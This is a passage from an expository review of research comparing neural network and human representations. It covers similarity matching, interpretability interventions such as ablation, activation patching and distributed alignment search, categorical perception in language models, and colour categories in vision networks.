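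Less flexible fitting made the right network easier to identify, but all the networks then predicted real people's judgments less well. Avitan and Golan suggest testing with pictures on which the networks disagree, instead of random ones. Their simulation was also easier than real research in one respect, since the right network was always among the 20 candidates, while no candidate in a real study is a human mind. The results show that the fitted network that best predicts people's judgments may not be the most human-like, but they don't show that fitted networks are unlike people.

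Researchers can avoid the scaling problem by asking systems that can follow instructions to judge similarity, because rescaling a hidden layer in the way described above would leave their answers unchanged. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) collected 35,000 similarity choices from each of 77 language models and built a similarity space from each model's answers. But the answers may not reflect how a model's layers arrange the objects.

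### Matching objects without their names

The correlation can be high even when the network and people disagree a lot. Suppose a network places all animals close together and far from all vehicles, but arranges the animals at random. The correlation would still be fairly high, because most of the large differences in the human table are between categories.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks and Human*, used a stricter test. Imagine two tables of distances between the same towns, one of which has lost the towns' names. If the distances are detailed enough, a patient reader can work out which town is which. Takahashi and colleagues did this with the human THINGS table and the tables of 27 networks, including untrained ones. Their method, *Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport*, looks for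 the assignment Γ that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*<sub>*ij*</sub> − *D*′<sub>*kl*</sub>)² Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> Γ<sub>*jl*</sub>

*D* is the human table, *D*′ is the network's, and Γ<sub>*ik*</sub> is how strongly the method matches object *i* in *D* to object *k* in *D*′. The sum is small when pairs that are close for people are matched to pairs that are close in the network. The method doesn't use the objects' names, so the researchers can use the names afterwards to count the correct matches.

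| Training | Correlation with people (RSA) | Objects matched correctly | Objects matched to the right category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with captions (CLIP) | about 0.5 | about 20% for the best | about 50% for the best |
| Images with category labels | about 0.4 | about 10% for the best | over 40% for the best |
| Images alone | about 0.4 for most | no better than chance | no better than chance (about 15%) |

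The three kinds of training barely differ in their correlations, but they do differ in how many objects are matched correctly. The best result was 26.2 per cent, for one version of CLIP. Even 20 per cent is far above the roughly one object in 1,854 that guessing would match, though it still leaves four objects in five with the wrong partner. Many of the wrong partners were similar in meaning to the right ones.

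Takahashi and colleagues conclude that language, in which they include category labels, helps networks learn the finer structure. The comparison with the CLIP networks is weak evidence on its own, because those networks also trained on different pictures from the others. Better evidence comes from networks first trained on images alone. After further training on labels for the same pictures, some went from matching no better than chance to matching about 10 per cent of objects.

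A failed match is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the method can get stuck on a poor assignment. For several CLIP networks, the assignment with the smallest sum was no more accurate than chance, even though the search had also found others that got around 10 per cent right, which nobody could have identified without knowing the answers. The networks trained on images alone never did much better than chance on single objects, but most of them grouped objects into human-like categories about as well as the networks trained on labels, so their agreement with people seems to be real but coarse.

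### The same neighbours for different reasons

Two systems could also agree on every distance but group things for different reasons. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for these reasons by treating a network as a participant in the THINGS experiment. They derived 20 million odd-one-out choices from one of the last layers of VGG-16, an older object-recognition network. They summarised these choices and the human ones by the same method, which gave 70 dimensions for the network and 68 for people.

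Two raters judged whether each dimension was mainly about meaning, such as "food-related", or about appearance, such as "round" or "green". People's dimensions were mostly about meaning, while far more of the network's were about appearance or a mixture of the two. Four other networks showed the same difference. The raters also found the network's dimensions harder to interpret, so some of the labels are uncertain.

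People and a network could both represent a lime and a head of broccoli as similar, but people would do so because both are food and the network because both are green.

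## Whether a network uses what it encodes

A network may encode a lime and broccoli similarly because both are green, but that doesn't show whether greenness affects how the network labels the lime. To find out, researchers have to change the activations that encode greenness and see whether the label changes. The result also bears on whether the network *represents* greenness or merely carries information about it.

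### What a representation needs besides information

Smoke carries information about fire. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains, the philosopher Fred Dretske held that information in this sense is always true, so smoke can't carry the information that there is a fire where there is none. A representation can be false, so it must involve more than information. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock. Both convey information, but only the thermometer arguably has the function of representing the temperature. A thermometer that reads 30 degrees in a snowstorm is therefore wrong in a way that a warm rock can't be.

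Nicholas Shea (2018) derives such functions from a system's history. On his account, roughly, part of a system represents a property if it correlates with that property and the correlation helps to explain how the system performs a task that selection or learning has shaped it to perform. Training gives a neural network a history of this kind. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on Shea and others for three conditions that researchers can test in language models:

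- *Information.* The activations carry information about the property. A probe that predicts the property on new inputs is enough to establish this.
- *Use.* The network uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation.* The activations can get the property wrong.

Suppose BERT, an early language model, wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and someone attributes the mistake to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. If that explanation is right, changing the activations to encode "noun" instead should make BERT classify the sentence as grammatical. If BERT uses information about nouns and verbs, removing that information should make its classifications less accurate. A probe can't test either prediction because it only reads activations, without changing them.

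The change also has to preserve the other information in the activations, which is difficult because the same activations carry information about many properties. In another of Harding's examples, BERT fills the gap in "The man with the children … at us" and gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". Researchers might erase the information about which nouns are plural and, in doing so, also scramble the information about which words belong together. If BERT then no longer favors "waves", they might conclude that it had been using the information about plurals, even though the scrambling could be the cause. Harding therefore requires that probes for other properties give the same readings before and after the change, but researchers can check only some of those properties.

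Not everyone accepts all three conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves out the misrepresentation condition. It also objects to tying representation to a particular task, because doing so makes claims about what a model represents less general.

### Zeroing, adding and swapping

Suppose the toy network from the first section has another unit in the same layer, called "copy", with the same incoming weights as "animal". The two units always output the same number. The network answers "alive" if "copy" is above 0.5 and "not alive" otherwise, and no other unit affects this answer. A probe can detect animals perfectly from either unit, and no amount of recording would reveal which one the network uses. Changing the robin's activations does:

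| Change to the robin's activations | Sky, animal, copy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 1, 1 | Alive |
| Set "animal" to zero | 10, 0, 1 | Alive |
| Set "copy" to zero | 10, 1, 0 | Not alive |
| Give "copy" its value for the penguin | 10, 1, 1 | Alive |
| Give "copy" its value for the aeroplane | 10, 1, 0 | Not alive |

The network doesn't use the "animal" unit for this answer, even though the unit carries the information. The "copy" unit can also misrepresent an input. If a bird-shaped kite made both units output 1, the network would wrongly answer "alive". Setting "copy" to zero would correct the mistake, unlike setting "animal" to zero.

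Removing part of a network's activity in this way is called *ablation*. Researchers can ablate single units or larger parts, such as the attention heads that a later section discusses. Since many properties seem to lie along directions that involve many units, researchers also ablate directions. For a direction **v** of length one, they subtract the part of the activation vector that lies along it:

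**h**′ = **h** − (**v** · **h**)**v**

They can also add a direction, **h**′ = **h** + α**v**, where α sets the strength. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) describes three ways to find a direction: comparing activations for inputs related to the concept, searching for a direction that produces the desired outputs, and using features found without labels, such as those of a sparse autoencoder. The simplest comparison takes the average activations with the concept and subtracts the average without it. In the toy network, the three animals average (6, 1, 1) and the aeroplane has (10, 0, 0), so the direction is (−4, 1, 1). Adding it to the aeroplane's activations changes the answer to "alive", but only the change to "copy" mattered. Successfully steering a network along a direction therefore doesn't show that the network uses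 every part of that direction.

*Activation patching* replaces activations with those from another input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a language model that knows where landmarks are:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but give that component the stored activations.
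3. See whether the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris".

If it does, the component probably helps the model to recall where a landmark is. Researchers can also patch along a single direction, which leaves the rest of the vector as it was:

**h**′ = **h** + (**v** · **h**<sub>source</sub> − **v** · **h**)**v**

### Testing a stated algorithm

In an *interchange intervention*, researchers patch a network and compare the result with the prediction of an explicit causal model, which is a set of variables and rules for how each depends on the others. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) use a puzzle that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The puzzle shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One possible causal model works out whether each pair matches, then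 compares the two results.

| | Left pair | Right pair | Left matches | Right matches | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | star, star | circle, square | yes | no | no |
| Source | star, triangle | circle, circle | no | yes | no |
| Base with "left matches" taken from the source | star, star | circle, square | no | no | yes |

The causal model predicts "yes", which neither input produces by itself. If copying some activations from the source run into the base run makes the network output "yes", that is good evidence that those activations carry "left matches". Copying the whole state would only reproduce the source's "no". The usual score, *interchange intervention accuracy*, is the percentage of such swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. The swap of John and Mary suggested earlier is a test of this kind.

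If the predictions hold for all the relevant swaps, the causal model is a *causal abstraction* of the network. It leaves out detail but correctly describes what the interventions do. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes this theory as a common language for explaining networks.

In a network trained on the puzzle, Geiger and colleagues report, no groups of units corresponded to the variables, but rotating the axes of a layer revealed them. It is easy to see why rotation can help. If one unit outputs *a* + *b* and another outputs *a* − *b*, copying either unit changes both quantities, but half the sum of the two units is *a* alone. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for such combinations automatically:

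1. Start with an arbitrary rotation of a layer's axes, and choose how many of the new axes will stand for the variable.
2. Run the network on a base and a source input, and rotate both activation vectors.
3. Copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, undo the rotation, and let the rest of the network run.
4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, to bring the answer closer to the causal model's prediction. Repeat with many pairs of inputs.
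5. Measure the accuracy on new pairs.

Even when a network scores well, it can be hard to say whether it misrepresents something. Suppose it follows the causal model except that it treats one particular star and triangle as matching. The network seems to misrepresent these shapes, but a more complicated causal model with this exception written into its rules would fit the network perfectly, and under that model the answer would not be a mistake. Geiger and colleagues point out that calling it a misrepresentation requires some reason to prefer the simpler model, even though it fits less well.

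### When an intervention misleads

Zeroing "copy" changes the toy network's answer only because no other unit takes over. Makelov and colleagues note that in language models, later components that are normally inactive may start to contribute when researchers disable an earlier one. An unchanged answer is therefore weak evidence that the network wasn't using the disabled component.

A changed answer can also mislead, because the intervention may create activations that no input would produce. For example, no picture gives the toy network an "animal" value of 0 and a "copy" value of 1. This combination is harmless in the toy network, but later layers of a real network may respond to an unfamiliar combination in ways they never do in ordinary runs. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) cites work by Grant and colleagues in which such interventions activated hidden pathways.

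Makelov and colleagues show how this can happen when patching along one direction. Their example is a three-unit network, but the same arithmetic works if the toy network gains a "spare" unit that outputs 0 for every picture. Let the score for "alive" be "copy" plus twice "spare", with the threshold still at 0.5. Now patch the robin with the aeroplane's activations along a direction that points equally towards "animal" and "spare":

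| | Sky | Animal | Copy | Spare | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Aeroplane | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robin after the patch | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The patch changes the answer to "not alive", although "copy", which alone determines the answer in ordinary runs, is still 1. The patch turns the two pictures' difference in "animal", which can't affect the answer, into a change in "spare", which can. Patching either unit alone would not change the answer. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion* because the direction seems to carry information that the network uses, when the patch has in fact activated a dormant pathway.

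They also found what looks like a real case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction for the order of the names in a part of the model that earlier research had found to contribute little. Patching along this direction reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent on average, while patching the whole part slightly strengthened the preference. When they kept only the portion of the direction that could affect later steps, the reduction fell to 13.5 per cent. By contrast, patching along a direction in the model's running vector reduced the preference by 140.7 per cent, which means that it typically reversed, and the reduction was still 127.5 per cent after the same check.

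Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that a good direction can fail the check. In the toy network, "copy" would fail it. Part of that unit's direction has no effect on the score, because a rise of 0.8 in "copy" and a fall of 0.4 in "spare" cancel out. With that part removed and the rest left at its reduced length, the patch lowers the robin's score only from 1 to 0.8. If the rest is scaled back to length one, the patch has its full effect, but so does a patch along what remains of the illusory direction. The check therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

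Wu and colleagues also think the GPT-2 result is too weak to count as a discovery, since the patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so one that shifts the preference by half is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The two groups disagree more about what to call the effect than about the geometry behind it. A patch can work through units that have no effect in ordinary runs, and anyone who wants to know how the network ordinarily gets its answers has to rule this out.

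Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole state, which involves no learning. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts add up to the effect of patching the whole, so if one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have the opposite effect. In the toy network, patching the whole state lowers the robin's score by 1, as does patching "copy" alone. Patching the illusory direction also lowers it by 1, but patching the direction that points towards "animal" and away from "spare" raises it by 1, so these two effects cancel.

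On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that intervene on a network's internal state, distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction to intervene on, typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole input instead of rewarding it for larger effects. A learned direction that changes the answer more is therefore not necessarily closer to what the network uses.

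### Any algorithm in almost any network

DAS normally allows only rotations, which assumes that the network encodes each variable along straight directions. That may be false, so it is tempting to allow curved maps as well. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if every reversible map is allowed, any network that solves a task implements any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that:

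- the possible inputs are countable, as sentences and digital images are;
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer;
- for every answer, each layer has some activations that would lead to it;
- the network is large enough to have room for the algorithm's variables.

Roughly, a flexible enough map can identify the inputs from the activations, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and produce activations that make the network give that output. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network, much as an overly powerful probe can.

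The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but on sentences like the one about Mary and John, Sutter and colleagues used curved maps to reach 100 per cent interchange intervention accuracy even with language models whose weights were random. Linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only when the model was fully trained. The curved maps failed when the test sentences contained names that were not in the data used to fit them, which suggests that they had memorised details of the training names.

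Geiger and colleagues accept that, in a minimal sense, the network implements all these algorithms, since the swaps control its answers, but they argue that not all of them *explain* what the network does. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, we can predict that the child will also solve it with arrows. A contrived map gives no reason to expect the same of a network. On this view, the important test is whether the causal model predicts behaviour on inputs unlike those used to find the map.

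Allowing only linear maps doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary language model that correctly chooses "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys". Its activations also distinguish "man" from "woman". A linear map can combine the direction for gender with the one that controls the verb, so that swapping "man" for "woman" along the combined direction changes "is" to "are". The swaps then fit the absurd rule that women take plural verbs, which the model never follows in ordinary runs. Unlike the "spare" unit, the direction that controls the verb is normally used by the model. The researchers found spurious features of this kind in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

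### Two ways to draw a skull

Networks with identical outputs can respond very differently to internal changes. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs its colour. Running the network for every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows everything the network can do. Each hidden unit's activations can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

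A network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by choosing the ones they liked, without a fixed target. Kumar and colleagues trained another network in the usual way until it drew the same skull. Inside, the evolved network came close to what they call a *unified factored representation*, in which one part of the network handles each regularity, such as symmetry, and separate regularities don't interfere with each other. The trained network had a *fractured entangled representation*, in which several disconnected parts did the same job and each was mixed up with unrelated parts. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights, the evolved networks were far better at changing a meaningful aspect of the picture while preserving the rest.

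These networks are tiny, and the evolved ones differ from the trained ones in their whole history, so the comparison doesn't establish what caused the difference. Whether large models are fractured and entangled is still a hypothesis. If they are, interventions on them will be hard to interpret. Ablating one fragment of a concept may change nothing because other fragments do the same job, and changing a whole concept may disturb others. Kumar and colleagues give the example of an image generator in which the units that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background. In such a network, it might be impossible to change one property and leave the others alone, as Harding requires.

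## Category boundaries and colour

Psychologists have known since the 1950s of an effect that makes a specific prediction about distances. In *categorical perception*, people tell two things apart more easily when a category boundary lies between them than when both belong to one category, even though the physical difference is the same. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, lists three signs of it:

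- Labels change abruptly at the boundary.
- Discrimination is better across the boundary than within a category.
- Distances between representations stretch at the boundary.

Labels alone produce only the first sign, a sharp boundary. For example, a fairground ride may admit only children over 140 centimetres, but the attendant doesn't see heights of 139 and 141 centimetres as more different than 135 and 137.

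Labelling alone can also produce what looks like the second sign. Suppose a listener remembers only the label she gives each sound. If she calls one sound "ba" 90 per cent of the time and another "ba" 10 per cent of the time, her labels for the two differ on 82 per cent of trials. If she calls two sounds "ba" 99 and 95 per cent of the time, her labels differ on only 6 per cent. She seems far better at telling sounds apart across the boundary, but only because she is comparing labels. According to Cacioli, the psychologist Bob McMurray argued in 2022 that many supposed cases of categorical perception fail a stricter test, which requires people to discriminate better than their labels alone would allow.

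### Speech sounds and colours

Alvin Liberman and colleagues (1957) synthesised a series of sounds that changed in equal steps from "ba" to "da". American listeners were better at telling a "ba" from a "da" than at telling apart two versions of "ba" that differed by the same amount. *Categorical Perception* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021) summarises later studies. Speakers of languages with different speech sounds discriminated between sounds differently, and researchers found similar effects for musical intervals, for faces morphed from Kennedy to Clinton, and in other animals.

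Learning can probably produce the effect, but may not always be necessary. *Are Colors Quanta of Light for Human Vision?* (2024) describes Lawrence's 1949 hypothesis that things become more distinct when people learn to respond to them differently, and more alike when people learn to respond to them in the same way. But Eimas and colleagues (1971) found the speech effect in children too young to talk.

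Researchers have long disagreed about the role of language in colour categories. Universalists hold that the categories come mainly from human vision. They cite Brent Berlin and Paul Kay (1969), who found eleven similar categories across languages, and the infants described earlier, who group colours before they can speak. Relativists reply that children find colour names hard to learn and that languages divide colours differently. *Human Perception as a Phenomenon of Quantization* (2022) reports that Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one word, "nol", for what English speakers call green and blue. *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition* (de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues, 2022) cites evidence from patients for both sides. One patient with a language impairment had trouble sorting colours, while another had trouble naming them but could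 still sort them.

*Categorical color perception shown in a cross-lingual comparison of visual search* tested whether English and Himba speakers could find one odd hue among twelve similar ones, a task that doesn't require naming colours. Both groups showed categorical perception at their own language's colour boundaries, including one that exists in Himba but not in English. But the study suggests that the effect depends on whether a task leads people to use their colour categories. If so, language may affect how people use what they see without changing how colours look to them. Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, describes the current consensus as moderate universality: cultures share broad patterns despite their differences.

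### Why learning to classify stretches the boundary

A network can classify things more reliably if it stretches the distances between its representations of inputs near a category boundary. A small error about the input can change the answer there, but not deep inside a category.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal make this precise with *Fisher information*, which measures how much a small change in the input affects a layer's activations, relative to the noise in them. If *x* is a position along a series of inputs and **h** is the vector of noisy activations, it is

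*F*<sub>code</sub>(*x*) = −∫ [∂² ln *P*(**h**|*x*) / ∂*x*²] *P*(**h**|*x*) d**h**

For a single unit with average output *f*(*x*) and Gaussian noise of constant variance σ², the formula reduces to *f*′(*x*)²/σ². Fisher information is therefore high where the unit's output changes steeply compared with its noise. When units have independent noise, their contributions add. An ideal observer of the activations could tell *x* from *x* + δ*x* with *d*′ = |δ*x*|√*F*<sub>code</sub>, where *d*′ is a standard measure of discriminability in experiments on people.

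A second quantity describes the categories themselves, whatever the network does. It measures how quickly the probability of each category *y* changes along the series:

*F*<sub>cat</sub>(*x*) = Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*′(*y*|*x*)² / *P*(*y*|*x*)

If there are two categories and the probability *P* of the second rises along an S-shaped (logistic) curve, *F*<sub>cat</sub> is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). This product is 0.25 at the boundary and 0.0099 where one category is 99 per cent certain, so *F*<sub>cat</sub> is about 25 times larger at the boundary.

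For a layer with many units, the information about the category that is lost through noise is roughly

½ ∫ [*F*<sub>cat</sub>(*x*) / *F*<sub>code</sub>(*x*)] *p*(*x*) d*x*

where *p*(*x*) is how common each input is. Learning to classify well means reducing this loss, and a layer with limited capacity does best by being most sensitive near the boundary. Say half of all inputs lie at a boundary where *F*<sub>cat</sub> is 25, the other half lie where it is 1, and the layer has a total *F*<sub>code</sub> of 12 to divide between the two places. Giving 6 to each leads to a loss of 1.08. Giving 10 to the boundary and 2 to the interior reduces the loss to 0.75, the lowest possible. The best division depends on what limits the layer, but in general *F*<sub>code</sub> should be high where *F*<sub>cat</sub> is high.

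### From a 4 to a 9

To test this, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal made pictures that changed smoothly from a handwritten 4 to a handwritten 9. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the picture from it, because mixing the pixels would only have laid one digit over the other. They moved step by step from the list for a 4 to the list for a 9, rebuilding a picture at each step. They then fed the pictures to a network with two hidden layers of 256 units and measured the cosine distance between its activations for neighbouring pictures, as a substitute for Fisher information.

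Before training, the distances were roughly equal along the series. After the network learned to classify digits, they peaked where its classification changed from 4 to 9, and the peak was sharper in the second layer than in the first. Averages over many other pairs of digits showed the same pattern.

A convolutional network trained to tell cats from dogs gave a similar result. The test pictures changed from a dog to a cat, then to another cat, another dog and back to the first dog. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring pictures were far apart only where the animal changed between cat and dog. Distances in the early layers mostly followed pixel differences, with the largest jump where a tongue appeared.

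Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, extended the theory to networks with many layers and to the error measure that most classifiers learn to reduce. In their analysis, training has to both find features that separate the categories and stretch the space of those features in the right places. They also found that the greatest stretching can be away from the boundary, because when one category varies more than the other, the peak of *F*<sub>cat</sub> moves into the more variable one, usually only slightly.

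This time they computed the Fisher information of the last hidden layer directly, for 31 pictures between a 4 and a 9, and averaged it over ten training runs. After training, the Fisher information peaked between the two categories, and the cosine distances followed almost the same curve. A network with four hidden layers gave the same result.

Fisher information also avoids the earlier problem with distances, because multiplying a unit's activations and their noise by ten leaves it unchanged. But classifiers normally run without noise, so researchers have to decide how much to add and where. These experiments also show only two of the three signs directly, sharp labelling and stretched distances. The researchers inferred better discrimination from the stretching and did not test whether the networks could tell two 4s apart.

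### Nine, ten and the trace of notation

Cacioli looked for the effect in six language models with between 3.8 and 9.2 billion weights. The models read numbers in sentences such as "Approximately 9 cases were observed", and Cacioli averaged each number's activation vectors over four sentences. Cacioli then tested which of two sets of predicted distances better matched the distances between these averages. In the first set, distance depended only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The second added a fixed amount for every pair on opposite sides of a boundary. The table shows how much this addition changed the rank correlation between predicted and measured distances, averaged over the middle layers of each model.

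| Numbers | Boundary tested | Change in correlation across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 20 | 10 | +0.023 to +0.087 |
| 70 to 130 | 100 | +0.162 to +0.476 |
| 11 to 19 | 15 (control) | Negative in all six |
| 130 to 170 | 150 (control) | +0.012 to +0.042 |
| −20 to 100 °C | About 22 °C, between cold and hot | −0.069 to −0.009 |

The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average of the other steps, while the step at 15 was about as long as the average of the others.

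Cacioli also asked the models to classify the numbers, for instance as having one digit or two. Gemma's answers switched exactly at 10 and Qwen's at 11 or 12, but those of Llama, Mistral and Phi never switched. Cacioli calls the first pattern "classic" categorical perception and the second "structural", because the distances stretch even though the model cannot state the category. However, some of these failures may have come from how the question was asked. Mistral mostly picked an answer by its position among the options, and Phi did no better than chance even when asked which of two numbers was larger. Llama is a better example of the structural pattern, since it compared numbers with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy but still could not sort them by number of digits.

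Whether this is categorical perception depends on what counts as an equal step. Liberman's sounds changed by equal physical amounts, so the extra distance between them had to come from the listener. The numbers 8, 9 and 10 are equally spaced in value, but 10 is written with an extra digit. Most of the models also receive 10 as more *tokens*, the pieces into which a language model divides text, than 8 or 9. By the original definition, the stretching could just reflect how people write numbers.

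Cacioli accepts that the written form is the main cause, but argues that categorical perception can arise this way. Results with invented words support the role of the written form. When seventeen such words, including "glorp" and "blicket", stood for positions in a series, the models showed almost no stretching, even after being told the order.

Llama complicates this explanation because it receives 9 and 10 as single tokens, so nothing in the input directly shows that 10 has more digits. It presumably learned the difference from how the numbers appear in text, so the stretching would be at least partly learned. The temperature result is also weak evidence that categories of meaning have no effect. "Hot" and "cold" have a vague boundary, as Cacioli notes, and the series from −20 to 100 included minus signs and changes in digit count that could have hidden a small effect at 22.

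The models compared numbers so accurately that Cacioli couldn't test whether they told numbers apart better across the boundary. In five of the six models, confidence was higher for pairs on opposite sides of it. The stretching is strongest in the middle and later layers, but it may contribute little to the answers. When Cacioli added a direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers to Llama's activations, the model's confidence changed by 0.621 at layer 5 but by only 0.018 at layer 16.

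### Colour borders without colour words

Colour is a better test than numerals, because hue can change smoothly in the picture itself. De Vries and colleagues took a network trained to recognise objects and replaced its last layer with a new classifier. They trained this classifier to sort pictures of a coloured word into classes, each covering a narrow band of hues, and then tested it on all the other hues. The borders between classes mostly stayed in place when the training bands moved, whereas they should have shifted if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum. Tests with four to nine bands suggested seven borders around the circle of hues, and these largely matched the borders found for ten people who did a similar matching task.

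Nobody had taught this network any colour names. Its training pictures alone do not explain its colour borders either, because a network trained on the same pictures to tell natural scenes from man-made ones did not divide hues in a human-like way. The training task seems to matter, perhaps because colour helps to identify many objects.

Akbarinia compared more tasks, using an odd-one-out test with four pictures of the same shape. Two were in the test colour, and the other two were typical examples of two colour categories, such as green and blue. If the network picked the green shape as the odd one out, the test colour counted as blue. Each test colour required 162,624 trials, covering 2,904 shapes and every pair of eight colour categories.

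Akbarinia ran the test on 24 networks that had the same design and the same roughly four million training images, but were trained on different tasks. Human-like categories appeared mostly in networks trained to recognise objects, classify scenes or divide pictures into meaningful parts, and were largely absent in networks trained on low-level tasks such as removing noise. The result for scenes seems to conflict with that of de Vries and colleagues, but their task, separating natural from man-made scenes, may require less colour information than recognising many kinds of scene.

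### Naming colours and belonging by degrees

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) asked six vision-language models to name colours. On 111 typical colours that people name consistently, the models gave the human name 83 to 100 per cent of the time. On a full set of 330 colours, they agreed with two mathematical models of human naming only 64 to 83 per cent of the time. A model's accuracy on typical reds is therefore a poor guide to where it puts the border between red and orange.

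The models also differed in how consistently they named colours. Gomez-Villa and colleagues showed each of 957 colours 100 times and counted the names that a model gave to at least one colour every time. GLM4.1V had 24 such names and Qwen2.5 had only two.

Matching colours to words is a separate ability. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) had 325 people and 162 models similar to CLIP match words to 480 colours from a board game. The models did well on foods and plants, but often defaulted to blue for abstract words.

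Single names also do not show that a colour can belong partly to two categories. In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) used COLIBRI, a model that gives every colour a degree of membership in each of 86 categories, based on a survey of 2,496 people. They compared COLIBRI's colour similarities with those of eleven vision transformers, using pictures of 330 coloured spheres.

A network could match COLIBRI just by representing how far apart colours look, so Igali and Shamoi controlled for a standard measure of colour distance with a *partial correlation*:

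*p* = (ρ<sub>*mf*</sub> − ρ<sub>*ml*</sub>ρ<sub>*fl*</sub>) / √[(1 − ρ<sub>*ml*</sub>²)(1 − ρ<sub>*fl*</sub>²)]

Here *m* stands for the network, *f* for COLIBRI and *l* for colour distance. If a network correlates with COLIBRI at 0.6, and both correlate with colour distance at 0.7, the partial correlation is only 0.22.

| How the networks learned | Correlation with COLIBRI | After controlling for colour distance |
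|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding hidden parts of pictures | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.47 |
| Images alone, without rebuilding them | 0.55 to 0.58 | 0.23 to 0.25 |
| Category labels | 0.46 to 0.56 | 0.16 to 0.24 |
| Captions | 0.44 to 0.56 | −0.03 to 0.28 |

The networks that reconstruct images clearly did best in Igali and Shamoi's test, whereas low-level tasks gave the least human-like categories in Akbarinia's. The results may conflict because the two tests measure different things. Akbarinia forced every colour into one category, and found that networks with different categories could still have similar underlying graded responses. When Igali and Shamoi also compared colours by their single strongest category, the eleven networks scored about the same.

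The COLIBRI reference may also favour networks that reconstruct images, because it calculates its categories from hue, saturation and intensity, which come directly from pixel values. Controlling for one measure of colour distance may not remove that advantage.

### What captions add

In Akbarinia's test, networks trained only on images matched up to 76 per cent of the human colour categories. CLIP, which also learned from captions, matched up to 89 per cent when Akbarinia tested only its vision layers, and up to 95 per cent when it chose among sentences such as "This is a blue shape". Akbarinia concludes that colour categories do not depend on language but that colour words partly shape them. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because CLIP also learned from different pictures than the other networks did.

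Gokan and Shapiro (2026), in *Alignment and Refinement*, compared 21 networks, some trained on images alone and others on images and language. They used patches of equal brightness on a grey background and measured how differently each layer responded to pairs of hues around the colour circle. In the first layer, both groups had categories centred on cyan, magenta and yellow, which Gokan and Shapiro attribute to efficient coding of the images. The networks trained with language had similar colour categories to one another after little training, and their categories changed less from layer to layer. Language strengthened minor distinctions that were already present in networks trained on images alone, rather than creating new categories.

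That result supports a moderate position in the debate about human colour categories, which is that vision determines which colour boundaries are possible and language makes some of them more important. A more direct test would be to train identical networks on the same pictures, with captions in languages that divide colours differently, such as English and Berinmo.

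## Typical members and levels of generality

Some members of a category are better examples of it than others, and a category usually belongs to a larger one, as robins are birds and birds are animals. A network could draw the same category boundaries as people and still differ from them in which members it represents as typical and how it nests categories.

### Good examples and everyday names

Eleanor Rosch, whose work led to prototype theory, asked people to rate how good an example of a category various things were. These ratings measure *typicality*. People rated an orange as an excellent example of a fruit and a squash as a poor one, and they rated a robin as a far better example of a bird than a bat.

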